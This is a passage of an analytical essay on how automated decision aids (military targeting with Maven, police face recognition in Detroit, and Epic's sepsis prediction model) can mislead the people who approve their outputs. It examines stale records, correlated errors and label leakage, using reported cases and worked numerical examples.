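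Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take staff hours. Officials told Bloomberg that, before the attack on Iran, much of this work took several minutes with Maven. CSIS argues that this speed need not reduce rigour, and cites exercises in which about 20 people matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Analysts who spend less time collecting data could spend more time checking it, but before the Iran war, the order for an overwhelming first strike seems to have used up the time saved. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) disputes that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The number of targets struck in a day cannot settle this, because it includes targets chosen by mistake.

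### How many old records are wrong?

Suppose that 1% of the sites on a target list change use each year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that a site keeps the same use for seven years is then 0.99⁷, or about 0.932, so about 68 of every 1,000 seven-year-old records would be wrong. The table shows how the number of wrong records per 1,000 depends on the rate of change and the age of the records.

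| Sites that change use each year | Records 1 year old | Records 7 years old | Records 10 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 68 | 96 |
| 5% | 50 | 302 | 401 |

Most of these errors would not involve a school. A barracks that becomes an ammunition depot has changed use but may still be a lawful target. If one change in ten turns a military site into a civilian one, the 68 wrong records include about seven civilian sites. The rate at which sites change use would also differ by kind, since an office on the edge of a shrinking base probably changes use more often than a missile silo. An intelligence agency could estimate the rate for each kind by checking a random sample of old records against new images.

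The order in which staff update records matters too. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), citing CNN, says that analysts reportedly updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and fixed sites later. That order makes sense if the danger is that the target has moved, because a missile launcher can be somewhere else within an hour. But a building's occupants can change, so all 68 wrong records in the example could still have perfect coordinates.

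If every reviewer works from the same record, all 68 errors remain after five reviews, even though the file now has five approvals. If one reviewer instead examines a recent image of each site and recognises 80% of the changed ones, about 14 errors remain. A second reviewer who does equally well, and whose oversights are unrelated to the first one's, would reduce them to about three. To get that benefit, the second reviewer should probably say what the building looks like before seeing the label or the first reviewer's answer.

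Many people usually work on a target, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, in a sequence the military calls the "kill chain". Having so many steps can make it seem that the basic facts are checked more often than they are. For example, a lawyer who decides whether US forces may attack a naval headquarters does not necessarily check that the building is a naval headquarters.

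Central Command had a team of civilian-harm specialists, who map the civilian surroundings of a target and assess who is likely to be there. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams across the Pentagon, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. None of the specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Bloomberg says it is unclear whether they would have raised doubts. But their maps probably draw on different data from the target record, so their review would have been more independent than another reading of that record.

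### Confident reviewers or bypassed warnings?

According to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, officials familiar with the investigation said confidence in the site's military classification remained high as the target moved through the reviews. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though Bloomberg could not establish why they did. On this account, people approved the target because they thought a person or program had already checked it.

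Three of CNN's sources gave a different account on 7 July. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that records needed to be re-verified, and that commanders set the alerts aside. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, and one source called it "obviously old info". In a later CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that two sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

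The two accounts could both be true of different people. Senior commanders may have dismissed the alerts while compiling the list, and later reviewers may have received the target with no alert attached. Both accounts could also be true of the same person, who saw the alert but stayed confident, believing naval bases rarely become schools. But if every reviewer saw the alert, it would be wrong to say they had no reason to doubt the record. Logs of what each person opened, and when, could settle the question.

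People also disagree about whether to blame the software. Semafor's sources blame the analysts who study satellite photos and compile target lists, and Semafor writes that an AI system would be unlikely to make this error. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was probably not the cause. The officials Bloomberg cites list over-reliance on AI as one cause, along with old intelligence, the rush and the staff cuts. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

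Palantir may be right about its contract, but that would not settle what went wrong. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that staff often come to understand a tool differently from what its contract says. Someone was responsible for telling staff what the software left out. If staff thought that Maven checked the age of records and it did not, then nobody may have been checking, even if each part of the system worked well.

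Most of these sources are anonymous, and many may work for organisations that would benefit from blaming a different one. Counting articles also overstates the number of sources, because Aydogan, Straight Arrow News and Common Dreams all repeat CNN's reporting about the warnings and add no sources to its three.

The Pentagon's findings might resolve some of this, but in mid-October its report was still not public, and a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. According to Cohen, lawmakers say the investigator submitted a first version in April. Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

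### A date without a hold

If CNN's sources are right, commanders had a warning about the age of the data, and it did not stop the strike. Such a warning is easy to dismiss when it appears on a large part of the list. Suppose it appears on all 1,000 of the seven-year-old records in the example. Dismissing any one warning looks reasonable, because the record has about a 93% chance of being right. But a commander who dismisses them all to start on time approves 68 wrong records, and perhaps nobody ever has to look at that total.

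The date on a target record can also mislead if each review resets it. A target that reviewers have approved every year then seems current even if nobody has looked at the building since 2016. The age shown on cockpit radar pictures had the same fault. A target record needs to show when a sensor last observed the site, separately from when someone last read the file.

Even a correct date shows only that something could have changed. Planners can use dates to sort a list by age and spend their time on the oldest records, or on old records of buildings in towns. A stored date also makes it harder for an approver to claim later that nobody could have known. But the approver can still go ahead without checking anything, and a commander with a deadline has a strong reason to do so.

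A hold would keep an old target off the approved list until an analyst had examined a recent image and recorded what the building appeared to be. If each check took half an hour, 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, and 20 analysts working 12-hour shifts would finish in just over two days. These figures are invented too, and a real check might take much longer, especially if a satellite had to photograph the site again.

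A hold on some targets does not delay strikes on the rest. Commanders could have struck the sites that analysts had checked and left the others for the following days, since the buildings would still be there. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and ships and crews can leave a base once a war begins, so some sites may be urgent. For those, a senior officer could override the hold and record a reason specific to each site. If one officer can override the hold for the whole list at once, the hold is no better than the warnings that CNN describes.

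American targeting doctrine already includes an optional check of this kind, called target vetting, in which analysts test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step for strikes on the first day of a campaign. If most people in the chain agreed, they could easily have assumed that the vetting had been done. Making vetting compulsory for records above a certain age would put those targets on hold until analysts had checked them.

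How much checking is practical is also a legal question, because the laws of war require an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives, according to Human Rights Watch. UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do this at Minab and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The Defense Department declined to comment on their report. If the checking would really have taken 20 analysts two days, it would be hard to call it unfeasible, because the attackers chose when the war started.

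### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that would disqualify it, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies. The idea is sound because reviewers who receive a target labelled as a naval facility tend to look for signs that it is one. A program designed to look for contrary evidence would check for the separate entrance, the football pitch or a school at the same address.

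The program's value depends on what it can search. The analyst's 2019 note was in a tool with no link to the targeting database, so a program that could read only that database would not have found it. Some targeting experts also favour an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. Public maps would be a useful second source because other people make them for other purposes, so the maps are unlikely to repeat an error in a military record. But an enemy could mark a command post as a school, so when a public map shows a civilian site at a target, the program should send the target to a person rather than remove it from the list automatically.

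If the software found 80% of the 68 wrong records in the example and wrongly flagged 5% of the 932 correct ones, it would flag about 54 wrong records and 47 correct ones. Analysts would have 101 sites to examine instead of 1,000, and the records for more than half of those sites would be wrong. A hold would also be much less burdensome, because it could begin with the flagged sites.

The other 899 targets would still include about 14 wrong records, or about 1 in 64, down from 1 in 15 on the original list. Approvers might still treat these targets as cleared. Some staff reportedly thought Maven looked for stale data before it had any such function, and they would have more reason to think so if it had one. The message "no disqualifying evidence found" could appear after the software searched last week's images or after it found nothing newer than 2016. The display should give the date of the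 newest image the software examined and name the databases the software could not reach. If there is no recent image, the hold should stay in place whatever the software finds.

The new functions also would not solve the problem that CNN's sources describe. If commanders set aside the alerts about old data because they were in a hurry, they could set aside alerts from Palantir's software for the same reason. The functions would help most if the officials Bloomberg cites are right and the reviewers believed the record.

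The person who described the functions gave no figures for how many errors they find or miss. The Pentagon could measure this before another war. It could mix old records of sites that have since changed use with records that are still correct, then let the software search only the data that existed at a chosen date. Minab should be one of the test cases, with the data as it stood on 27 February 2026.

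## Face recognition in police work: when the second source copies the first

At Belgrade and Minab, the reviewers relied on records that shared one error. When a detective follows up a face search by showing photographs to a witness, the second source is a person rather than another record, but the witness can still repeat the software's error. In three Detroit cases known by the end of 2024, police arrested an innocent person after a witness confirmed the software's candidate. In each case the software had already found someone who looked like the offender, so the witness was likely to see the same resemblance.

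### How a face search produces a list

A search starts with a *probe image*, typically a still from a security camera. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), written for one of the men Detroit police wrongly arrested, describes the steps. The software finds the face, turns its features into a set of numbers called a template, and compares that with a stored template for every photograph in a collection, the *gallery*. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software lists the photographs with the highest scores. Some systems list only photographs that score above a threshold, while others return a fixed number however low the scores are.

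Police and lawyers sometimes call the similarity score a confidence score, but it measures only how alike two templates are. Two photographs get the same score whether the gallery holds a thousand faces or 50 million. The chance that they show the same person is much lower with the larger gallery, because it contains far more strangers who happen to look like the offender. The chance also depends on whether the offender is in the gallery at all, which the software cannot determine. Vendors also use different scales, so a score of 0.98 from one program may mean something different from 0.98 in another.

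### Ten million photographs

Suppose a gallery holds 10 million photographs, one per person, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. A search makes 10 million comparisons, so it yields about 10 false candidates. If the offender is in the gallery and the software finds him, the list has about 11 people, 10 of them innocent. If he isn't in the gallery, the list looks much the same, but all of the roughly 10 people on it are innocent.

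With a stricter threshold of one false match in 100 million, only about one search in ten would produce a false candidate. But the stricter search may miss the real offender if his picture is blurred. King explains that as the resolution of the probe image falls, the scores of true matches drop towards those of false ones.

King also cites tests by the US standards institute, NIST, in which false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. In his own research, he found higher rates for people with darker skin but could not fully explain why. If the rate is ten times higher for faces like the offender's, a search will produce many more innocent candidates. According to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), the wrongly arrested person is Black in nearly every known US lawsuit of this kind. The ACLU, a civil liberties group,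 has represented one of those arrested.

The order of the list carries information. In *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), a Michigan State Police examiner testified that with a very clear probe, the person is usually among the top 25. With a poorer one, she typically looks through as many as 150. Checking more candidates is a reasonable way to avoid missing the offender, but it gives her more lookalikes to compare when she has less detail to tell them apart. The ACLU cites research finding that people choosing a match from such lists are wrong about half the time.

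### Robert Williams's expired licence

On 2 October 2018, a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Five months later, Detroit police sent stills from the shop's camera to the Michigan State Police, who searched about 49 million images, including current and expired driver's licences. The thief wore a baseball cap and never faced the camera. King estimates that the thief's face filled about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told King that some programs could work with 35 pixels between the eyes if the picture was otherwise nearly ideal.

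| Search | Photographs returned | Result for Robert Williams |
|---|---|---|
| State gallery, software from about 2018 | 243 | Expired licence photo in ninth place, current licence photo absent |
| State gallery, software from about 2011 | 243 | No licence photo of him |
| FBI gallery | None | Not returned |

The state's two programs always returned either 243 photographs or none, so a long list did not indicate a good match. The FBI's empty result is weak evidence about Williams because his photograph may not have been in its gallery, and King doubts that the older state program could handle such a poor image. The absence of Williams's current licence photograph is more troubling. It was in the same gallery as his old one, but the program that ranked the old one ninth left it out of the 243 results. This suggests that his high rank depended heavily on chance details of one old picture, though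 it doesn't prove he was innocent.

Coulson picked out the expired photograph and compared it with the probe by eye. She rated the probe "poor" and recorded that features including the hairline, ears, eyebrows and jawline were hidden or not visible. A supervisor approved the comparison four minutes after receiving it. Coulson testified that she wrote reports only on comparisons that produced leads, so the detective would have had no report on the eight photographs ranked above Williams's.

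The detective then put Williams's current licence photograph in a line-up with five others. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, according to ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), but the shop did not want to make its staff appear in court. The security contractor who picked Williams had only watched the video, so she was repeating the software's comparison with the same footage. The complaint adds that police had told her about the face match, and that she held a still from the video beside the line-up as she chose.

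The detective's warrant request called the search result a "hit". The complaint says he left out several facts, including that the contractor was not an eyewitness, that the matching photograph came from a licence years out of date, and that the newer licence photograph had not matched. These are one side's allegations, and Detroit settled without admitting liability, but King's review of the testimony and police records supports the account of the photographs and the line-up. A magistrate issued the warrant, and police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* reports that the county prosecutor later apologised and said the case "should not have been issued".

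### Porcha Woodruff and the 73 candidates

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, and she spent 10 hours in jail, according to Michigan Public (2025). The face recognition search used an image of a woman in a hat, looking to one side. It covered arrest photographs and returned 73 candidates, all of whom were innocent if the real offender had never been arrested in Michigan.

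The photograph of Woodruff dated from 2019, so it was at least three years old. A detective could not tell from the date alone whether a newer one existed. In the Williams case, the ACLU's lawyers had learned that the Michigan systems could return an old photograph without alerting the user to newer ones in the database.

The carjacking victim identified Woodruff, and she was a much better witness than someone who had only seen a video. But another source conflicted with her identification. Judge Judith Levy's ruling, *Opinion granting Defs MSJ* (2025), describes how police had arrested a man for the same crime and shown him a picture of his alleged accomplice. He gave a different woman's name and said she was a Facebook friend, though he soon said he could not remember her surname. He may have been lying to protect someone, but a detective can test such a claim by checking his friends list,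 and the result would not depend on whose face resembled the picture.

Levy dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit in August 2025. She found the arrest troubling, but held that Woodruff had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

### Why the witness adds so little

A line-up tests a witness's memory only if an innocent suspect is no more likely to be picked than the *fillers*, the other people in it. In the Detroit cases, software chose the suspects because they resembled the offender, while officers picked the fillers by hand from a much smaller pool. Margaret Kovera, an eyewitness evidence specialist whose report on the Williams case the ACLU quotes, thought it highly probable that Williams matched the thief better than any of the fillers did. An honest witness with a hazy memory would therefore tend to pick him.

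An example, again with invented numbers, shows the effect. Suppose the suspect is one of the eleven people on the list above, so the odds that he is the offender are 1 to 10, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the offender than the fillers do, she picks him 5% of the time. Her choice then has a likelihood ratio of 12, which raises the chance that he is guilty from 9% to about 55%. But if an innocent suspect is a close lookalike, she may pick him 40% of the time. The ratio is then 1.5, and the chance of guilt rises only to about 13%. The detective's file contains the same signed identification in both cases.

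The face search and the witness both rely on facial appearance, so a strong resemblance can mislead both, even if the witness has never heard of the software and police run the line-up perfectly. The satellites and radars of the missile warning system, by contrast, respond to different signals.

One possible remedy is to fill the line-up with other faces from the candidate list, so that everyone in it resembles the offender. That would protect an innocent suspect, but a witness who remembered the offender might be unable to pick him out. Under Detroit's rules, officers should avoid such fillers and must instead have evidence against the suspect before holding any line-up.

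### Detroit's rules since 2024

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 and paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The new police rules are part of U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), which the court can enforce for four years. The most important ones work as holds:

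- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that reliable, independent evidence links the suspect to the crime. A face match alone does not count.
- Police may not make an arrest or request a warrant on the strength of a face match and a line-up together. They need further independent evidence.
- Only someone who saw the offender in person may view a line-up. The officer showing the photographs must not know which one is the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness about the face search.
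- The line-up may not include the photograph that the search returned.

The ban on using the returned photograph would not have protected Williams, because the detective had already replaced it with his current licence photo, which showed the same lookalike. The requirement for independent evidence before the line-up matters much more, since police seem to have had none against him.

The rules also improve what the detective sees. The report on a match must show the probe before and after any editing, describe its defects, and give the date of the matching photograph. It must also state how many other photographs of that person the gallery holds and when each was taken. The form has a box for the number of images the search produced, but none for the candidate's rank or for why the examiner rejected the other images. The report must accompany any warrant request that names the candidate,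 so a judge can read it too.

A second examiner and a supervisor must agree with each match before it leaves the unit. Police call these approvals "independent sign offs" in a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). But the directive does not require the second examiner to search the list without knowing the first one's choice. Judging whether two photographs show the same person is a very different task from deciding whether any of 243 photographs is a match.

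Detroit's rules are stricter than the courts have been so far. According to the ACLU, the officer's warrant application for Woodruff relied on a face match and a line-up. If so, Detroit now forbids an arrest on evidence that Judge Levy did not find too weak.

### Cases reported in 2025 and 2026

Few police forces elsewhere have adopted such limits, though *After a Bad Start in Boston in 2013* (Gross, 2025) reports that Massachusetts and other states have been reworking their rules. In Florida, Robert Dillon is suing over his arrest in August 2024. Police had run a grainy image through a face search and accused him of trying to lure a child at a restaurant. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and had never been to the city, according to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*. The distance was a good reason to ask for evidence that he had travelled, although it did not rule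 him out.

In Ohio, a judge threw out evidence from a search warrant in a case that also depended on what the approver knew. The ACLU of Ohio argues in *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* that the detective concealed the face search and told the court there had been an "identification". Prosecutors appealed in January 2025, and the argument continued in an April 2026 brief published by the defence lawyers' association (NACDL, 2026).

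Sometimes the parties dispute whether police used the software at all. A woman named Crutchfield sued Detroit over an arrest that she blames on a false face match. Police told Michigan Public (2025) that they never ran her face through the software and found her through a licence plate seen at the scene. Detroit's rules require police to log every search and keep the audit trail for at least one year. That record should settle the question if police keep it long enough.

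Elsewhere, a suspect may never learn that police ran a face recognition search. The ACLU's brief cites a Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 cases in 15 states, which found that police routinely failed to tell defendants about the searches. The known wrongful arrests are therefore probably an undercount, and nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

### The police case for searching

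Police make a serious argument that a face search only suggests where to look, and that the arrests went wrong because detectives did too little afterwards. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said in 2020 that the technology used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. That was his impression rather than a measurement, but even a source that is right once in 25 times could help a detective who has no suspect. The search narrows millions of people to a few, and an alibi or a fingerprint may quickly rule out the innocent ones. The software has also improved a great deal. King reports accuracy as high as 99.99% for the best programs when they search 12 million police photographs under ideal conditions.

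Whether the searches are worthwhile depends on how many leads turn out to be right. Detroit's police must tell their civilian board every week how many searches they ran and how many produced a lead. The number of leads shows how often an examiner found a plausible face, which may happen often in a large gallery even when the offender isn't in it. The department's annual report must also give the number of cases in which the technology "assisted". A fairer test would follow every lead and count how many were later confirmed, and how many refuted, by DNA, fingerprints or other independent evidence.

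### What a detective or judge needs to see

| Information | What it would have revealed about Williams |
|---|---|
| The original probe and its defects | A dark, partly hidden face with under 20 or so pixels between the eyes |
| The date of the matching photograph, and any newer ones | An expired licence matched, and the current one did not |
| The other candidates and why the examiner rejected them | Eight photographs ranked higher, and another program did not return his |
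| Who made the identification, and what that person had seen and heard | A contractor who knew of the match and had seen only the video |
| Evidence gathered without knowledge of the match | No fingerprints, DNA or statements from people in the shop, according to the complaint |

Evidence gathered before anyone knew of the match is the most valuable, because the suspect's name cannot have influenced it. Even a vague description from a witness on the day of the crime is useful. Detectives can seldom collect everything in advance, since they often need a name before they can request phone records or compare DNA. They can still have a laboratory compare the DNA without telling the staff about the face match, and they can choose checks that could clear the suspect. Williams's lawyers say that a basic check of his movements would have shown that he was driving home from work, outside Detroit,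 when the thief was in the shop.

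## Hospital prediction tools: what clinicians are told about an alert

In the Detroit cases, witnesses repeated the software's mistake, but in a hospital the software can repeat a doctor's suspicion. A doctor who suspects an illness orders tests and drugs for it, and a program that reads those orders then raises an alert about the same illness. Researchers suspect that this happened with a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

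The approver is the doctor or nurse who receives the alert and decides whether to examine, test or treat the patient. Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so even an hour's warning would help.

### A score every 20 minutes

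Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, which hospital staff use to enter measurements, test results and orders. Its customers include 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic built its first sepsis model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and released it in 2018.

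The model was a logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact in the record a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a score. It produced a new score, from 0 to 100, every 20 minutes. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more set off an alert. Epic had suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. AUROC is a standard measure of the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

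Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified it using billing codes, the labels hospitals attach to a stay to get paid. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

### Three answers from one model

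Kamran and colleagues examined when the model made its accurate predictions. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and recorded the highest score each stay had reached by a cut-off time. They then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which looks for bacteria) or a lactate test (lactate can rise when organs are short of oxygen), because any of these could mean a clinician already suspected sepsis.

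| Scores counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first relevant order as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient had become septic, which Kamran and colleagues consider clinically meaningless. The second row resembles the 2021 test. The third comes closest to what a hospital wants from an early warning, and in that row the alert didn't help identify patients with sepsis. About 5% of flagged patients had it, the same as among all patients. The alert's likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, as it was for the lamp at Three Mile Island.

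In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the definition, so the third row describes the usual situation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUROCs for this version of the model range from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital can't interpret any of them without knowing how the testers defined sepsis and at what point they stopped counting predictions.

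### Hearing your own suspicion back

The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give because they already suspect an infection. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, thought some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). Researchers call this *label leakage* because the inputs contain part of the answer.

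Suppose a doctor examines a patient at 10:00, puts the chance of sepsis at 30%, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 10:20 the model recalculates with the antibiotic order in the record, and an alert appears. If nothing else has changed, the alert gives her no new information. But if she treats it as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, she counts her own suspicion twice and raises her estimate from 30% to about 63%.

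A nurse who starts a shift at 11:00 and has not read the orders, however, learns from the same alert that a colleague is worried about this patient. So the evidence in an alert depends partly on who receives it, and no single confidence score can reflect that. A line such as "score rose after antibiotic order at 10:04" would help both of them, because the doctor would recognise her own order and the nurse would know whom to ask.

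Circularity probably explains only part of the drop in the table. Records also hold less information early in a stay. A typical sepsis patient's record held 22 orders when the first relevant order appeared and 79 when the patient met the definition. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 as the cut-off moved earlier, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If predicting sooner lowered both scores by about the same amount, it would account for 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, and reliance on clinicians' orders would account for the other 0.06. This division is rough, but it suggests that early sepsis is hard to predict and that the orders made the Epic model look better than it was.

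An order is also an imperfect sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. More than a third of the lactate tests came from order sets, which bundle several tests together, so some doctors may have requested lactate without thinking of sepsis.

Epic replied that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published findings of benefits for patients. The model could help patients even if it mostly reflects what doctors already suspect, since an alert could prompt a nurse to give a drug sooner. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no faster with the model.

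### A test that nobody ordered

A patient's record also reflects doctors' decisions not to order tests. Doctors tend to order a lactate test for patients who worry them, so a missing result suggests that the doctor was less worried, not that the patient's lactate was normal. A hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, shows how different a missing result and a normal one can be.

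| Lactate test | Patients | With sepsis | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High result | 46 | 30 | 65% |
| Normal result | 154 | 10 | 6.5% |
| Never ordered | 800 | 10 | 1.25% |

Patients with a normal result are about five times as likely to have sepsis as patients with no result, because someone was worried enough to test them. A program that fills in missing results with a typical value, as the one in the pump example might, would put all 800 untested patients in the wrong row.

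Designers can avoid this by letting the model use "never ordered" as an input. The model's scores will then be more accurate on average, but they will again include the doctor's judgement. "Never ordered" lowers the score because doctors are usually right not to worry. For the ten untested patients who do have sepsis, the score is low because the doctor missed the signs, and an independent warning would matter most for these patients.

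What a model learns from missing tests also depends on local testing habits. If the hospital starts testing everyone on admission, most people with a normal result will be patients nobody was worried about, and the model's old weights will overstate their risk. A blank box on a screen could mean that nobody ordered the test or that the laboratory has not finished it. In the second case, the doctor is worried and the result could be normal or abnormal.

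### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. A hospital can adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the new model in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. A clinician who has read about "the Epic sepsis model" needs to know which version her hospital uses.

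The new version outperformed the first at all four health systems studied, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 patient encounters. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the sepsis cases the model caught, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the health system. The model therefore does more than flag patients whom doctors have already started testing or treating.

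The same score means different things at different hospitals, though. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need a threshold of 14 and Emory, in Georgia, would need 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Epic advises disregarding scores from the first hour if the laboratory has not yet returned a complete blood count, a routine test, because such scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who became septic within that hour without a count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total. For a patient in that first hour, the lack of an alert is no reassurance, and the screen should display "no reliable score yet" instead of showing nothing.

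The test itself is also still somewhat circular. The researchers counted a patient as septic if the record showed failing organs and a suspected infection, which they identified by a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics.

If nobody suspected or treated a patient's sepsis, the test counts that patient as not having had it. A correct alert for such a patient would be recorded as a false alarm, so the test penalises the model for detecting sepsis that doctors missed.

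An alert can also prompt the tests and treatment that make it count as correct. Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing for a reason other than sepsis, an alert appears, and the doctor orders a culture and antibiotics to be safe. The patient now meets the definition of sepsis, and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk and respond that the rate of sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced. But all four health systems had already used the old model's alerts, so a stable rate can't show whether those alerts had inflated it.

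The official time of onset may be late as well. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis used in the 2026 test. Clinicians probably think of sepsis sooner when answering a survey about it than when working on a busy ward. Still, when a model sends an alert four hours before the official onset, a good doctor may have recognised the sepsis three hours earlier.

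### Wrong advice and unsure advice

Long experience did not fully protect the radiologists in the mammogram experiment from wrong suggestions, and knowing about AI may not be enough either. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists several studies in which clinicians deferred to incorrect advice. One was a 2026 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which physicians trained in AI literacy made diagnoses with the help of a language model.

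LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs, three-quarters of them physicians, to learn what a system should show when it is unsure. They asked about AI agents that could write prescriptions without a doctor checking each one. Utah is already trying something similar, with an agent that processes renewals for 192 drugs.

The survey gave two possible reasons why an agent might have low confidence and pass a case to a clinician. Either several drugs are defensible and the evidence does not clearly favour any of them, or the agent's training data contained few similar patients. Statisticians call the first *aleatoric* uncertainty and the second *epistemic* uncertainty. More data might remove the second but would not remove the first. The distinction is close to the one between conflict and ignorance in the missile warnings.

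| | Several defensible drugs | Unfamiliar patient |
|---|---|---|
| Show the competing drugs, with a confidence value for each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Show only the patient's clinical data | 15.3% | 46.9% |

About 60% of the clinicians said the two situations called for fundamentally different approaches, while 23% would have handled both the same way. The clinicians were divided about the unfamiliar patient, and some wrote that they would like to see both the options and the data. A screen could show the data first and keep the options behind a button, so that clinicians form their own view before seeing the agent's.

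LaRocco and colleagues would show no recommendation for an unfamiliar patient, because the model has no tested basis for one and automation bias could do the most harm in such cases. That seems right, but it works only if the system detects that the patient is unfamiliar. A model can give a high-confidence prediction for someone unlike anyone in its training data, and then no clinician would see the case.

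Two-thirds of respondents would not permit AI prescribing unless the agent stopped and called a clinician when its confidence was low. The respondents rated such an agent as safer than one that never stopped if its confidence was well calibrated, but less safe if it was badly calibrated, perhaps because clinicians who expect to be called stop watching.

The survey recorded stated preferences, mostly from a single university hospital system, and did not test whether the preferred display would improve prescribing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a display can raise confidence without improving accuracy. Support for automation was also low in this sample, with no more than 5% of respondents supporting unsupervised new prescriptions of any kind.

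### What US developers have to disclose

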